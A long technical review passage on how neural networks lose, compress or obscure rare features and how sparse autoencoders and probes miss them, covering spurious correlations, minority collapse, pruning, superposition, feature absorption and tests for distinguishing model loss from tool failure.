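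The researchers also found a case where the method fails. Like Shah and colleagues, they used pictures with a digit above a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in 99% of the training pictures, the few exceptions were enough to make the network learn the harder feature, the vehicle, and a new last layer could identify it almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. When the digit always matched, the new layer did only about as well as one on top of a network trained only on digits, which scored 61%.

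Retraining the last layer can also leave part of a bias in place. In ImageNet networks, it raised the share of decisions that followed an object's shape rather than its texture from 21% to 34%. Training a whole network on pictures without the usual textures raised that share to 81%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports results on skin-lesion images, where a patch is a spurious feature. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64% to 86%, but lowered it on benign lesions without one. The researchers question whether the new layer stops using all the spurious features.

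These results are compatible with the mode theory, which describes only a network's output. They fit the information bottleneck less well, because under that account a network would keep information about the bird and discard information about the background, while these networks represent both.

### Why a larger network can do worse

A common remedy for biased data is to give examples from small groups extra weight in training. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that this works poorly in large networks (*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, 2020). They trained networks of different widths on the CelebA face dataset, weighting the examples so that every group counted equally. Error on the worst group was 25.6% in the narrowest network and more than 60% in the widest, even though average error fell with width. Without the extra weight, networks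 of every width did badly on the worst group.

The wide networks classified every blond man in the training data correctly but failed on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorizing, and they argue that large networks tend towards solutions that require less memorizing. Their simulation had 3,000 examples, of which 90% followed a shortcut. By a calculation from their settings, even the best classifier using only the core feature would misclassify about 16% of the examples, or 480, because that feature is noisy. The shortcut has almost no noise and fails only on the 300 exceptions, so a large network has fewer examples to memorize if it uses the shortcut. A small network cannot memorize 300 heavily weighted examples, so it has to rely on the core feature.

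When only half the examples followed the shortcut, larger models did better on the worst group too. Dropping majority examples until the groups were balanced also helped. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data then did about as well as a small model trained on all of it.

The Waterbirds version of the experiment kept the image features fixed and varied only how many random combinations of them a classifier could use. The worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 combinations and at least 42.4% with enough combinations to fit every training example. The larger set contains more information about the bird, so lost information did not cause the higher error.

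### When memorization preserves rare cases

Memorization can help small groups. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) counts an example as memorized if the network is much more likely to label it correctly when it is in the training data than when it isn't. Many memorized examples are outliers or mislabeled, but memorizing others significantly improves accuracy on similar-looking test examples.

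This supports Feldman's long-tail theory. If a data set contains only one photograph of an unusual kind of truck, the network has to learn from that photograph or do badly on all trucks of that kind. Under-represented groups therefore benefit most from memorization.

The two results concern different situations. A network that memorizes the only picture of a rare truck can compare new trucks with it. Memorizing photographs of a few blond men helps the network with very similar photographs, but it also removes the training errors that would have pushed the network away from the shortcut.

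### Minority collapse

Some classes have so few examples that the output layer stops telling them apart. In a classifier, this layer has one weight vector for each class and scores the class by how well the input's representation matches that vector. When all classes are equally common, long training pushes these vectors as far apart as possible. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when some classes are much larger than others.

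Fang and colleagues analysed a simplified model that treats the representations entering the last layer as free variables and limits the average size of these representations and of the weight vectors. Large classes account for most of the loss, so the best solution uses most of the available size to separate them. As the imbalance grows, the weight vectors of the small classes move closer together. In the numerical solutions they merge at a finite ratio, though the proof covers only the limit of infinite imbalance. Once they merge, the network gives all the small classes the same probability for any input, which Fang and colleagues call minority collapse.

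The same pattern appeared in real networks trained on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes. Complete collapse can take an extreme imbalance. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with seven large classes and three small ones, it occurred at a ratio of 5,000 to 1, which leaves one picture in each small class. The two naturally unbalanced data sets that the paper mentions have ratios of about 8 to 1 and more than 100 to 1. But the small classes' weight vectors move closer together well before they merge, and stronger weight decay makes them merge earlier.

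Oversampling, which repeats examples from small classes, partly helps. On FashionMNIST, with five large classes each 1,000 times the size of the five small ones, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on the small classes from 34% to 53%. Repeating examples until all classes were the same size never gave the best result.

It is less clear whether the information also disappears from the hidden layers. In the simplified model it does, because small classes with identical weight vectors and equal numbers of examples have the same best representation, so they become identical in the last hidden layer. In the real networks, Fang and colleagues measured only the angles and lengths of the output weights, so the hidden layers may still distinguish the small classes. If they do, a new last layer could separate those classes again.

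### Pruning and quantization

Pruning shrinks a network by setting many of its weights to zero, and quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. Both can leave average accuracy almost unchanged, so Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked at individual ImageNet classes. They trained 30 networks for each level of pruning and counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average.

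| Compression | Average accuracy | Classes affected unevenly, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 |
| 8-bit fixed-point quantization | 76.5% | 119 |

The significance test would flag about 50 classes by chance, so the results at the first level of pruning show little. The effect is clear at 50% pruning and above. Some classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated.

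The pictures that pruned and unpruned networks usually labelled differently were often difficult or ambiguous. Volunteers judged that 44% of a sample of these pictures required distinguishing between very similar classes, compared with 9% of other pictures, and that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, again compared with 9%. ImageNet's classes are similar in size, so the study is stronger evidence that pruning harms hard cases than that it harms rare ones.

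A follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* by Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), measured the effect on groups in CelebA. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered average accuracy at recognising blond hair only from 94.7% to 93.4%. The researchers stress that the false positive rate rose by 49.5% for men and by 6.3% for women. Converting their relative changes into absolute rates gives a more mixed picture:

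| Error | Men, before → after | Women, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Not blond, labelled blond | 0.9% → 1.4% | 4.1% → 4.4% |
| Blond, labelled not blond | 62.7% → 67.9% | 19.1% → 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.4% → 3.0% | 7.2% → 8.9% |

The 49.5% increase is for men who are not blond, who make up 41% of the pictures. Blond men, the rare group, are in the second row. The networks already missed most blond men before pruning, and the error rate for this group then rose by less than the rate for blond women. Total error grew by about a quarter for both men and women, but by 36% for older people and 21% for younger ones. Pruning affects groups unevenly, but the rarest group doesn't always have the largest increase in error.

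### When rare features share space

A network may have to represent more features than its vectors have dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in a model that compresses a list of n features, x, into m numbers, h, and tries to reconstruct the list:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction in which the model stores one feature, and b is a list of constants. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, weighted by each feature's importance.

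Without the ReLU, the best such a model can do is keep the m most important features and drop the rest, much like a spectral cutoff. With the ReLU, it can give a feature its own dimension, have it share a dimension with other features, or not represent it at all. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

A model with one dimension can store two equally important features by making the first positive and the second negative, so h = x₁ − x₂. If only the first is active, at 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0), which is perfect. If the second is also active, at 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the reconstruction is (0.3, 0) instead of (0.8, 0.5). Sharing the dimension causes errors only when both features are active. The table compares the average total error of sharing with that of dropping the second feature and always guessing its average.

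| How often each feature is active | Error if the model drops one | Error if they share |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% of the time | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Rare features can therefore share space with little error. If only the second feature becomes rarer, both errors shrink almost in proportion, so rarity alone is not a reason to drop it here.

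With more features, rarity can determine whether a feature is kept. Elhage and colleagues trained models with five equally important features and two dimensions. When each feature was active 5% of the time, the best solution arranged the five directions as a regular pentagon. When one feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution dropped it and stored the other four as two opposite pairs. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap, so one active feature looks like a weak signal of its neighbours. In opposite pairs, the ReLU removes this interference unless both members of a pair are active. Keeping the fifth feature therefore increases the error on the common ones, and if the fifth is rare enough, dropping it gives a lower total error.

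How a feature is stored also depends on which other features occur with it. The models tended to use opposite directions for features that never occurred together and perpendicular directions for features that always did. If there was too little space to keep features perpendicular, the models sometimes merged them into one and lost the difference between them.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, extended the model to 10,000 equally important features. Below a critical width, the features split into a group with strong representations and a group whose vectors had almost no length, even when all were equally frequent. With an average of E features active at once out of n, the critical width grows roughly in proportion to

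E · ln(n/E)

Doubling the number of active features requires almost twice the width. When some features were more common than others, wider models added the common ones first and the rare ones last, and the common ones also received more space.

The sharp boundary may depend on the architecture. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports that the boundary was mostly unclear in toy models that divide their computation among several sub-networks. All these toy models are given their features and only have to reconstruct them, so they can't show how a shortcut displaces a feature that is harder to compute.

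### A narrow language model

*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) applies a similar capacity formula to a real language model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", in this case Pythia-410M, whose vectors have 1,024 dimensions. Sarkar and Deka used a sparse autoencoder to count about 28,700 features in a middle layer of the teacher, each active less than 1% of the time on average. By their formula, one dimension has room for about 27 such features, so a student with 128 dimensions should lose 88% of the teacher's features.

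Linear probes for six broad properties still worked almost as well on this student as on the teacher. Accuracy at recognising French fell from 99.4% to 98.9%, and the largest drop was for sports, from 96.5% to 94.1%. Sarkar and Deka suggest that hundreds of finer features support each broad property, and that enough of these survive for the probes to work.

They did not probe the finer features, so the 88% is a prediction. Width also doesn't explain all of the student's remaining error, because a student as wide as the teacher still had 44% as much. French is common in web text, so a rare language or dialect would be a harder test.

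A shortage of dimensions is more likely to make a feature hard to read than to erase it because, according to a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues, even narrow transformers almost surely give different texts different vectors. Sarkar and Deka say that the data processing inequality makes the dropped features unrecoverable, but the student computes its vectors from the text, not from the teacher's features.

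### Erased, hard to read or unused?

Few of these experiments tested for erasure directly, so some of the classifications below are tentative.

| Finding | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Core features in Waterbirds and CelebA networks | Close to unused | A new last layer can read them, but the original one gave them too little weight |
| Vehicle below a digit that always matches the label | Hard to read | A linear decoder mostly fails; a stronger one might succeed |
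| Bird type in larger Waterbirds models | Close to unused | The image features stayed fixed |
| Memorized rare examples | Not discarded | They improve predictions for similar inputs |
| Small classes after minority collapse | Unused by the output, possibly erased | Researchers measured only the output weights |
| Cases harmed by pruning or quantization | Unknown | Researchers measured only predictions |
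| Features the toy models drop | Erased or hard to read | Depends on whether the feature's vector is exactly zero or only very short |
| Features that share a dimension | Hard to read when active together | They interfere with each other |
| Fine features in the narrow language model | Probably hard to read | A prediction from the width, without probes |

Last-layer retraining could also help classify the effects of pruning. Researchers could freeze a pruned and an unpruned network, train a new last layer for each on the same balanced data, and compare their accuracy on blond men. If the accuracy gap closed, pruning would have mainly changed how the output used hair colour. If the gap remained, pruning would have either made hair colour harder to read or erased it, and researchers would need stronger decoders to find out which.

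## Which features do sparse autoencoders miss?

Interpretability tools also discard detail. A probe tests for a feature that a researcher chose in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces its own list of features from a network's representations. That list is incomplete, and it is especially likely to omit rare features.

### How an SAE works

An SAE takes a representation x, such as the residual stream at one token position, and rebuilds it in two steps. The encoder computes an activation for each latent in the dictionary:

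fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + cᵢ)

The decoder multiplies each latent's direction dᵢ, a vector of length 1, by its activation and adds up the results, together with a constant vector b:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ·dᵢ

Training adjusts wᵢ, cᵢ, dᵢ and b to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which pushes most activations to zero. In this section, λ is not an eigenvalue. Because of superposition, the dictionary usually has many more latents than the representation has dimensions. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each input.

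### Rarity and the penalty

Suppose a concept occurs in a fraction p of inputs, where it adds a vector of length a to the representation, and no other latent covers that direction. Without a latent of its own, each occurrence adds a² to the loss. With one, an occurrence adds (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. Averaged over all inputs, the latent then saves

p·(a − λ/2)²

This holds if a is greater than λ/2. Otherwise the best activation is zero and the latent saves nothing.

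The saving shrinks with p but never turns negative, so the penalty alone doesn't select against rare concepts. With enough latents and data, every concept stronger than λ/2 would get one. When latents are scarce, concepts have to compete for them. Here are five invented concepts, with λ = 2:

| Concept | Share of inputs | Strength a | Saving from a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 3 | 0.4 |
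| B | 1% | 3 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.1% | 3 | 0.004 |
| D | 1% | 1.5 | 0.0025 |
| E | 10% | 1 | 0 |

The best dictionary with two latents covers A and B. A third latent would go to C, which is ten times rarer than D but twice as strong. E never gets a latent, although it is as common as A.

When λ is small, representing a concept reduces the loss by about p·a², which for a rare concept is roughly its contribution to the variance. An SAE therefore ranks features much as a spectral cutoff does. Because the objective doesn't take the model's output into account, an SAE can leave out a faint feature with a large effect on the answer, like the hard features in Lampinen and colleagues' networks, in favor of a strong feature with no effect.

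Sparse autoencoders also learn rare features more slowly. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the same error in a latent's direction produces a smaller update when the feature is rarer. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank, the rarest of 16,384 features takes at least 16,384 times as long as the most common one to reduce its error by the same fraction. The paper proposes dividing the update by the feature's frequency. Without this correction, a rare feature may be missing only because training stopped too soon.

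### London boroughs

The best-known measurement of what SAEs miss comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

To look for a concept, the researchers gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the concept. The model could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many areas, but even in the largest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

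They then tested 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared the results with how often each name appeared in text like the SAEs' training data. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent was always slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

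| Latents in the dictionary | Live latents | A concept has an even chance of a latent if it occurs slightly less often than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones, so the threshold fell only about 11-fold. Some of the latents counted as dead may have been working properly. A latent for a concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens would have a 43% chance of never activating in a sample of 10 million.

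By the same rule, capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues expect the training data needed to grow in proportion.

They also warn that the reconstruction may still contain a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The search therefore showed only that it could find no dedicated latent for 40% of the boroughs, not that the SAE had lost them. The frequency results also don't show whether the SAE or the model was responsible for the missing latents, because the two had learned from very similar data. The boroughs are better evidence against the SAE because the model could clearly name them, though it may not have had a separate direction for each one at the layer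 in question.

### Common features can use up latents

In the simplest case, every feature is either present or absent, and one latent is enough to represent it. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show that in this case the best SAE with N latents represents the N most common features, which fits the Claude 3 Sonnet results.

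Other features vary continuously, such as the time of year, which a model might represent as a position on a circle. A single direction can't capture this kind of feature, called a feature manifold. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling as they added latents, up to several dozen, each active on a short arc. An SAE may therefore reduce its loss more by dividing a common feature's circle into finer arcs than by covering another rare feature.

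How serious this is depends on two rates. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+s), and the loss on a manifold with n latents is proportional to n^−g. If g is greater than s, the number of features covered grows in proportion to the number of latents. If g is smaller than s, it grows only as

N^((1+g)/(1+s))

With s = 0.5 and g = 0.1, ten times as many latents would cover only 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents still covered just 3 million features.

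Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. In their toy experiments, the problem largely disappeared when the points also varied in their distance from the centre. The Claude 3 Sonnet results are mildly reassuring too. The frequency threshold fell as fast as the number of live latents rose, and it should have fallen more slowly if common manifolds had taken up a growing share of the latents. But those tests covered only concepts with one-word names, in dictionaries with up to 12 million live latents.

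### Rare latents change from run to run

Training an SAE twice on the same data from different random starting points produces two different dictionaries. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, matched the latents in each pair of dictionaries one to one and measured the cosine similarity between the directions of matched latents, which is 1 if the directions are identical. The table shows their results for a TopK SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M.

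| Times active per million tokens | Number of latents | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Low similarity usually meant that the two latents stood for different things. When a language model compared written explanations of matched latents, it scored the most similar pairs an average of 8.3 out of 10 and the least similar 1.7. A researcher who finds an interesting rare latent should therefore check whether it reappears in a second run.

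Song and colleagues trained an SAE with only 80 latents on synthetic data with 800 features, divided into ten equal-sized clusters of very different frequency. The number of latents per cluster grew roughly as the cluster's frequency to the power 1.4. By that formula, the most common cluster gets about 38 latents and the one ten times rarer gets one or two, so the SAE magnifies the imbalance in the data.

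SAE runs can disagree with each other even when their dictionaries recover the features well. When the SAE had 160 latents for 80 equally common features, it scored 0.95 on feature recovery, but two runs scored 0.77 on agreement with each other. When there are more latents than features, several directions can match the same feature equally well.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (October 2026) traced part of the problem to the encoder, which has to estimate all the activations in a single step. They replaced it with sparse coding, which searches for the best activations for each input separately before every update to the dictionary. They also re-estimated the active latents' strengths without the sparsity penalty and discouraged near-duplicate latents.

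The method was tested on synthetic data with known features, about 60 of them active at a time. The table shows how closely two ordinary SAEs recovered the features' true directions when all features were equally common.

| Features in the data | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| about 3,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| about 6,000 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| about 9,000 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| about 12,000 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

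The ordinary SAEs failed on the larger dictionaries even though no feature was rare, so the frequency calculation can't be the whole explanation. Recovery fell further when some features were much more common than others. Sparse coding was nearly perfect in all 16 combinations of dictionary size and imbalance.

The gains on real models were smaller. Across two image models and two small language models, the directions of the sparse-coding latents were 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average of six SAE variants, but only 1.9% more consistent than the best variant. Sparse coding also takes more computation, and Choi and colleagues did not test it on models with billions of parameters. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, and a method could find the same directions in every run but still miss some features.

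### Splitting and absorption

Even when an SAE has learned a feature, the latent that seems to represent it may not fire every time the feature is present. Larger dictionaries often replace one general latent with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

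Researchers disagree about whether feature splitting is a fault. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *C²R* that it wastes latents on variations of known concepts and hides the general concept that the model uses. Choi and colleagues count something similar as progress. In their sparse-coding dictionaries for an image model, a smaller dictionary had one latent for golden retrievers, while a larger one had six for details such as fur, tails and muzzles. The right level of detail depends on what the researcher wants to explain, which the SAE objective doesn't include.

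Feature absorption is harder to defend. A latent may fire on words that start with S, except for "short", because the latent for "short" has taken over that information. Jin and colleagues show why the sparsity penalty favors this. Suppose the vector for "short" has a component of length 3 along a "starts with S" direction and a component of length 4 along a perpendicular direction specific to the word. Two separate latents would have activations of 3 and 4, for a total penalty of 7λ. A single latent along the combined vector would have an activation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Both solutions reconstruct the vector perfectly. Training a TopK SAE also favors absorption, because the combined latent uses one of the k places instead of two.

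The reconstruction still contains the first-letter information, but anyone who relies on the "starts with S" latent will miss it. Similarly, a latent that seems to detect deception could fail to activate on one kind of deception that has its own latent.

Absorption tends to increase as SAEs get wider and sparser. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measured this for all 26 letters. A word counted as absorbed if a probe could identify its first letter, none of the letter's main latents fired, and some other latent carried at least 40% of the letter's signal. In some very sparse SAEs, the main latents fired on as little as 9% of a letter's words, and no other latent replaced them on the rest. These SAEs had no real latent for the letter, which can also produce a low absorption rate.

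Jin and colleagues compared each letter's frequency with its absorption rate in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Over all 26 letters, absorption rose slightly with frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.40 (p = 0.04) and an ordinary correlation of 0.30 that was not significant. The rare letters Q, J and X had rates below 10%, similar to or lower than those for common letters such as C and S. A plausible reason is that absorption requires a second latent for a specific word, and common letters have more words that are frequent enough to get one.

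The test covers only one SAE, and even Q is far more common in text than most concepts the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries missed. The test suggests that absorption and missing latents are separate problems. A very rare feature is more likely to have no latent than to have one with gaps.

A dictionary can also lose the specific features and keep only the general one. *HiPACE* (2026) uses the word absorption for this case too, with fruit as the general concept and apples, bananas and pears as the specific ones. Suppose k specific concepts are active, each active latent costs λ, and each specific detail that the SAE fails to reconstruct costs r². One shared latent then costs λ + k·r² in total, and k separate latents cost k·λ. The shared latent is cheaper if

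λ > r²·k/(k − 1)

With r = 0.5 and three active concepts, the threshold is 0.375. The formula again does not depend on frequency, so a strong penalty can remove the differences between common concepts as easily as those between rare ones.

Several new designs reduce absorption. Jin and colleagues add a penalty that discourages latents with similar directions from sharing a concept. On Gemma-2-2B, it lowered the average absorption rate from 19% to 7% without hurting reconstruction. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) arranges the latents in a tree and allows a specific latent to fire only if its general parent fires.

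### Tests against human labels

None of these measurements shows how many of the concepts that matter to people have a matching latent. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (June 2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using two image models and bird photographs labelled for details such as bill shape and underpart colour. Groups of up to three latents matched the labels better than single latents did, as one would expect if SAEs split features. All the SAEs still did much worse than linear probes.

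The researchers also edited about 2,900 bird pictures to change one detail at a time, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off. For TopK SAEs trained on one of the image models, latents matched the labels better as the dictionary grew, up to 2,048 latents. But they responded best to the edits in small dictionaries, and much worse as the dictionaries grew. In a large dictionary, some latent will correlate with almost any label, perhaps because it detects something that often occurs with it.

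Purple underparts are rare in this collection, and none of the four pictures that most strongly activated the matching latents showed them. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training examples, though it is a single case from an SAE with only 256 latents. Another error was unrelated to rarity. The latents that best matched orange upperparts also responded to birds with orange underparts, so they detected the colour but not its position.

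### Training an SAE on one subject

Researchers can train an SAE on a narrower range of text, where the concepts they care about are more common, instead of building ever larger dictionaries. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) took a general SAE and trained it further on a single subject. For physics, they started with about 9,000 tokens of physics papers and added similar passages from a collection of web text until they had 13.9 million tokens.

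Searching by meaning worked better than matching words, especially when the researchers tested the SAE on physics text in a different format. To see which rare terms the SAE covered, they listed the ten output tokens each latent made most likely. The specialised SAE covered significantly more of the rare tokens in physics papers than an SAE trained further on general web text.

They also changed the loss. The usual average lets common concepts dominate, so they used a tilted loss, which gives more weight to examples that the SAE reconstructs badly:

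(1/t)·ln[(1/N)·Σ e^(t·Lᵢ)]

Lᵢ is the ordinary SAE loss on example i, N is the number of examples in the batch, and t sets the tilt. A batch might have 99 examples with a loss of 1 and one example, containing a rare concept, with a loss of 5.

| Tilt t | Tilted loss | Weight of the rare example in the update |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 (ordinary average) | 1.04 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.43 | 36% |
| 5 | 4.08 | almost 100% |

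The tilted loss improved detection of rare concepts but gave less precise control over individual ones. It also can't distinguish a rare concept from garbled text that is hard to reconstruct for other reasons.

Muhamed and colleagues tried their specialised SAEs on Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. A classifier on top of Pythia-70M had to distinguish professors from nurses, but all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. The researchers searched for the latents through which gender influenced the classifier, switched them off, and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Worst-group accuracy was 12.5% higher with specialised SAEs than with general ones.

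This gain came from the choice of training text, since the researchers used the ordinary loss in this experiment. It is indirect evidence about rare features, because gender is very common in biographies, and the specialised SAEs may have helped by separating it from profession more cleanly. The researchers also used balanced data to choose which latents to switch off, and someone trying to fix a biased classifier may not have such data.

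### What the reconstruction error reveals

We can learn little about missing rare features from the size of an SAE's reconstruction error, the part of a representation it fails to rebuild. Suppose a concept occurs in one token out of a million and accounts for half of the squared length of the vector there. Missing it completely would add only about 0.00005% of the total squared length to the error.

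Another test replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how well the model still predicts text. It has a similar weakness because it averages over all tokens. It also can't reveal absorption. The standard SAEs that Jin and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B fully preserved the model's average prediction loss, even though about a fifth of the test words were absorbed.

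The structure of the error is more useful than its size. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that much of the error consists of features, sometimes called dark matter, that have their own directions but that the SAE has not learned. One can test this by fitting a linear function to predict the error vector from the original activation. If the error were noise unrelated to the activation, the prediction would fail.

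A linear function can also predict part of the error that comes from features the SAE does have, because the sparsity penalty makes the SAE underestimate them. In the earlier example with λ = 2, a concept of strength 3 gets an activation of 2, which leaves an error of length 1 in the same direction every time the concept occurs. Researchers therefore need to correct for this shrinkage before they attribute the predictable error to features without a latent.

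## How can one tell a feature the model lost from one the tool missed?

When an interpretability tool finds no sign of a feature, the model may have lost it, the tool may have missed it, or the text may never have contained it. Five tests help separate these explanations. It makes sense to check the text first, because the other tests reveal little without enough examples of the feature.

### Does the feature occur in the data?

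If a concept occurs in a fraction p of tokens, the chance of finding it at least once in N tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

This reaches 95% when pN is about 3. For a concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens, that means about 300,000 tokens.

| Frequency of the concept | Tokens for a 95% chance of one occurrence | Expected occurrences in 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
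| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 0.01 |

These figures hold only if occurrences are independent, but concepts cluster in documents. If a text that mentions the concept does so 20 times on average, a frequency of 1 in 100,000 tokens means one such text per 2 million tokens. Having a 95% chance of finding one then requires 6 million tokens, and the 100 examples in 10 million tokens come from about five texts.

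A hundred examples may also be too few. In the worked example near the beginning, the best possible guess at the faintly encoded bit B was right 54% of the time. To be 80% likely to distinguish that from chance accuracy at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 960 test cases. If half of them must contain a concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens, researchers have to search about 48 million tokens, and more to find examples for training the probe.

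Collecting or writing examples on purpose is faster, but it can introduce other differences. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) took harmful and harmless prompts from different data sets and found that the prompts also differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a probe could have learned to detect the brackets. Pairs of texts that differ only in the feature avoid this problem.

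### Can a decoder read it from the representation?

The next step is to train a linear probe on the original representation and, if it fails, to try stronger decoders. Even if they all fail, the representation may still contain the feature in a form that is hard to decode.

Researchers should run the same probes on a copy of the network with random weights. Random layers pass on much of their input, so a probe can often read a feature from a network that has learned nothing. If the trained network scores about the same, the feature has survived, but there is no evidence that the model learned to represent it. If it scores clearly lower, training has made the feature harder to read.

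Which tokens the probe reads also matters. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, scored tokens by how well their vectors aligned with a concept's direction. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens belonging to a concept scored above the 98th percentile of unrelated tokens, but most images containing the concept had at least one token that stood out. On a collection of everyday photographs, detection from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision's last token had an F1 score of 0.36 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). Averaging over tokens gave 0.67, and using only the highest-scoring tokens gave 0.83. A researcher who tried only the last token might have concluded that the model had lost many of these concepts.

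Researchers can check whether an SAE missed the feature by training the same kind of probe on its reconstructions. The SAE computes these from the representation alone, so they can't contain information that the representation lacks.

| Probe on the representation | Probe on the reconstruction | Best single latent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The SAE has a latent for the feature |
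| Works | Works | Fails | The SAE spreads the feature over several latents |
| Works | Fails | Fails | The SAE dropped the feature or made it harder to read |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Unclear: the feature may be erased, hard to read or too rare in the data |

### How sparse autoencoders compare with probes

Smith and colleagues made this comparison with Gemma 2 9B, trying to detect prompts with harmful intent, including prompts disguised by tricks that were not in the training examples. Linear probes on the residual stream were nearly perfect. A single SAE latent could not even fit the training examples. About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new tricks, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes on the SAE's full reconstructions also did significantly worse on the new prompts, so the SAE had discarded or distorted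 something that a linear probe could read in the model.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks. They tested whether a practitioner choosing among five ordinary kinds of probe would get better results if SAE probes were added to the choice. With plenty of balanced data, adding SAE probes made the results slightly worse. It brought no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, or when only 5% of examples were in the rarer class. SAE probes beat the ordinary ones on only 2.2% of the data sets.

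When the SAE probes could use latents from every token instead of only the last, they won 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when the team looked hard for a strong alternative. The study is weaker evidence about very rare features, because 5% is thousands of times the frequency of the London boroughs that lacked latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries.

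A tool can seem to have a feature and still miss many cases. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, ranking a random sentence with the phrase above one without it 99% of the time. On French translations this fell to 64%, where guessing would give 50%, and the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all.

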